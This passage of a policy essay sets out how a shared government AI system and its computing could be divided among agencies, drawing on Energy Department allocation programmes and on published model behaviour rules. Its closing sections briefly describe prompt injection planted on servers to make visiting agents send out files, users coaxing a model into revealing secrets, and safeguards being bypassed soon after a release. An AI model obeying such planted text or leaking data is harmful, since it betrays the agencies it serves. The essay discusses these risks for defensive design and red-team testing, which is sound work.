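| INCITE | Up to 60% | Large research projects from anywhere in the world, chosen mainly on scientific merit |
| ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) | 30% | Projects close to the department's own mission, including responses to national emergencies |
| Director's discretion | 10% | Trial runs, strategic work and other projects that the laboratories choose |

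The department uses different shares at its computing centre in Berkeley, where NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility* assigns 80% to the department's science programmes, 10% to ALCC and 10% to the director. So the department decides what each machine is mainly for, and the programmes then choose among their own applicants, without a single ranking of all users.

INCITE's shortage is worse than the one in the invented case, where requests came to 1.6 times the supply. For 2026, applicants asked for 82 million node-hours on Frontier (one node-hour is an hour on one of its 9,856 computing units), about 2.2 times the 37 million the programme had to give. Reviewers thought 88% of the 142 proposals deserved time, but only 75 projects got any.

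INCITE makes exaggeration difficult by asking for evidence. Applicants have to show how their programs perform on the machine or a similar one, and reviewers judge whether the amount requested is reasonable. Applicants without measurements can ask the laboratory's director for a little time to make them. A small trial allocation would also suit searches for software flaws, because it is hard to predict how long they will take. An operator could give each new job 5 units, look at the results, and then decide whether to give it 50.

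ALCC uses harder limits. DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information* warns that the programme might not review a proposal that asks for more than the maximum. ALCC also takes time back from slow users. Under DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that had used less than 10% of its hours by November 1, 2026 would lose a quarter of what remained. A project that had used only 50,000 of its million hours would lose 237,500. This discourages hoarding, but it also gives a slow project a reason to spend hours on useless work in late October.

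INCITE also has a floor, committing 10% of its time to researchers who are less than ten years past their doctorates and have not led an INCITE project before. In 2026 early-career researchers won 16%, so the floor didn't act as a cap. A similar floor could protect an office such as safety testing, as long as nobody treated it as a limit on that office's share.

The 10% discretionary share would be useful for emergencies, but it has to come out of some office's allocation. If the operator in the example kept 100 units in reserve and otherwise applied the floor rule, military planning would still get 500 units and every other office would get 100. The entire reserve would come from signals intelligence, which would drop from 200 units to 100. The NSA would notice the cut at once, so the committee ought to work out such effects before announcing a reserve.

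The Energy Department's method would be harder to use for secret work. The INCITE programme bans classified information from its machines, and for 2026 it relied on 109 outside experts from around the world. A panel judging the NSA's requests would need security clearances, and many people with both clearance and expertise work for the competing agencies. INCITE also makes its awards only once a year, but a cyber defender may need computing time the same day.

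### What tradable credits would change

At Berkeley, each project's computing time works like a bank balance, and the project stops when the balance reaches zero. An AI operator could also let offices trade their balances.

Suppose each office in the example gets weekly credits equal to its share under the floor rule, and one credit covers one unit of work. Safety testing has nothing to test this week, so it lends its 100 credits to civilian cyber defence, which can now do 200 units. Three weeks later, a company releases a new model. Cyber defence returns the credits, and safety testing can finish its 150-unit evaluation in one week instead of two.

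Credits also make exaggeration pointless. Signals intelligence can say that it needs 800 units, but it can get only 200 unless it has saved or borrowed credits. Trading also provides information that a ranking lacks. An office that offers two credits next month for one today probably does consider its work urgent.

Letting offices save credits causes a problem because computing time can't be stored. If all five offices saved their credits for a week, the data centre would stand idle, and the following week the offices would have 2,000 credits to spend on 1,000 units. Credits would have to expire, or each unit would have to require more credits in busy weeks.

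Selling credits for money would be a mistake, because the Pentagon's AI contracts are so much larger than any civilian department's that it could outbid them all. The Energy Department does sell time on one new machine, the Lux supercomputer, and its terms show how a price can exclude small users. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, the department's national programme for AI in science, according to OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs the machine. The other half is for paying customers, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month commitment, so there is room for at most five at a time.

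Some trades would also be harmful even if both offices agreed. The benefits of safety testing go mostly to other people, so the managers of the testing office may give up their computing too readily, particularly if a more powerful office asks. The committee could make the testing office's floor untradable. Trades could also reveal secrets. If a military command suddenly bought up everyone's credits, the other offices could guess that an operation was coming, so a trusted intermediary would have to hide buyers' identities.

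The committee would still have to decide how many credits each office starts with, and the offices would fight over that as hard as they fight over rank. Credits mainly help offices use their shares better once the committee has decided.

### Checks that have nothing to do with computing

An operator should make several other checks before looking at the ranking, because a top-ranked job may be illegal or may ruin someone else's operation.

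Each job needs a stated legal authority and a named official who vouches for it. The operator doesn't have to be an expert on Title 10 and Title 50, but it should reject any job that cites no authority. An AI agent also needs checks while it runs, because its work can change into something that requires a different authority. For example, an agent might copy files from a foreign server, which is spying, and then delete them, which may be a military operation. The system should stop the agent before it deletes anything and ask for the second authority.

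Deconfliction requires a list of the servers, people and programs that agencies are already working on, but no agency will want the others to read its list. A small office with access to all the lists could tell an agency only that a conflict exists and whom to call. Agencies sometimes hope to avoid even this disclosure by comparing scrambled versions of their entries. Simple scrambling would fail for internet addresses, because the older type has only about 4.3 billion possible values and a computer can try them all. The agencies would need a secret key or a more complex method of comparison.

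An emergency override lets an official set aside the ranking when something urgent happens. Suppose hackers are attacking hospitals, and civilian cyber defence needs its full 300 units a week instead of 100. If the override lasts three days, the extra computing comes to about 86 units. If nobody remembers to end it, it takes 10,400 units from the other offices in a year, more than ten weeks of the data centre's entire output. The override should therefore end automatically, and only a different official should be able to renew it.

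Commerce set an expiry date when it used its own emergency powers in August. It ordered companies to sell certain recycled minerals and tungsten scrap only to buyers in the United States. The order lasts one year, though Commerce can extend it (Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues, 2026), and companies can ask for exceptions at any time during it (Pillsbury, 2026). Interior's new rule adds a stronger safeguard. Its secretary must make written findings, and the president must approve them, before Interior can control how a material is distributed across the civilian market. That would be excessive for a three-day override, but it might suit one that took an agency's whole allocation for months.

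An office that loses its place also needs somewhere to appeal. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process gives agencies five business days just to respond to a new flaw, which would take up the whole working week in this example. One senior official from outside the competing offices could instead decide within a few hours. If even that was too slow, the official could give the office extra computing the next week. Commerce's regulation, *Part 700 Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (eCFR, 2026), has separate sections for exceptions and appeals. An AI rule should also separate them, because an office that thinks the operator made a mistake has a different complaint from one that accepts the rule but can't accept this week's result.

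The allocation rule wouldn't work without good records. For every job, the log should show who asked, for which agency, under what legal authority and rank, how much computing it used, and which data and networks it accessed. Interior's rule requires companies to keep their records for at least three years, which would be a sensible minimum here too. The operator shouldn't be able to edit the log, and one inspector should be able to read all of it. The inspector's copy would need at least as much protection as the model.

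### Enforcing the rule inside the system

Some of these checks can run automatically, but the system must first identify who is making the request. The Energy Department has been building part of what this requires. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that 20 federal agencies, including the Pentagon, have joined the mission with a combined commitment of more than $5 billion. Its platform will offer a choice of AI models through a single sign-on, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Users sign in through their own institution, which vouches for them. A laboratory leader involved said this had been an administrative challenge as well as a technical one.

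The platform is for science, and a sign-on alone would be too weak a control for hacking or spying. It can confirm that a user works for CISA, but not that the task is lawful. The system should combine the user's identity with the agency's legal powers and the approval for the specific task, and check all three again whenever the AI agent tries something new. It would also have to remove people's old access promptly when they changed jobs. Otherwise, a user who moved from the NSA to the Treasury might keep the powers of both.

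Separate copies of the model give more protection. Each agency can run the same model on its own group of chips, with its own memory and files, so that nothing the CIA enters reaches the Treasury. The data centre's scheduling software can enforce the allocation by changing how many chips each copy gets. The operators of Lux plan to adjust its divisions this way as demand changes. But every copy needs a minimum number of chips to run, and those chips are wasted when its agency has no work. Five small offices might do better to share one copy and separate only their data.

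Agencies can divide their data into compartments, each open only to certain people. The safest design checks permission before the model sees a document. If a Treasury analyst asks about a foreign bank, the system searches only the files that the analyst may read, and the model can't reveal an NSA intercept that it never received. Giving the model everything and telling it to keep secrets would be much riskier, because a user might talk it into revealing them. Training the shared model on the NSA's intercepts creates the same risk, because parts of them may turn up in answers to other agencies. The operator should train only the NSA's own copy on them, even though the other agencies then lose the benefit of what it learns.

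The last layer is the model's own behaviour when instructions conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" in which the company's basic rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built the service, then those of the user. Text that the model finds in a web page, a file or another program's output has no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to the "operator" that runs the service, then to the user. But users have some protections that an operator can't remove, so the ranking isn't strict.

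In a shared government system, the office running the model would be the operator and the agencies' staff would be the users. The operator could tell the model that a user works for CISA and may search American utilities' software but may not connect to foreign networks. The user couldn't cancel that limit by claiming to have the president's permission. Giving outside text little authority matters just as much in hacking and spying, because an enemy can leave a message on a server telling any visiting AI agent to send its files elsewhere.

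The companies wrote these rules mainly for commercial products, and parts of them suit a government badly. The rules don't cover what a model should do when two agencies of equal standing give it contradictory orders about the same server, so the government would have to settle the conflict before either order reached the model. Both lists also rank the supplier first, which is close to what the Pentagon objected to in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's constitution says that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit the document, so it may not describe how a version for national security work behaves.

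Models don't always follow the order they were trained to follow, either. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. That is a good reason to leave the passwords for the most dangerous actions with a separate office, as was done with the capsules of the early atomic bombs. Inspectors could then, for example, sign in as an invented CISA analyst, ask the model to delete files on a foreign server, and check whether the sign-on, the legal check, the model and the network would each stop the request on its own.
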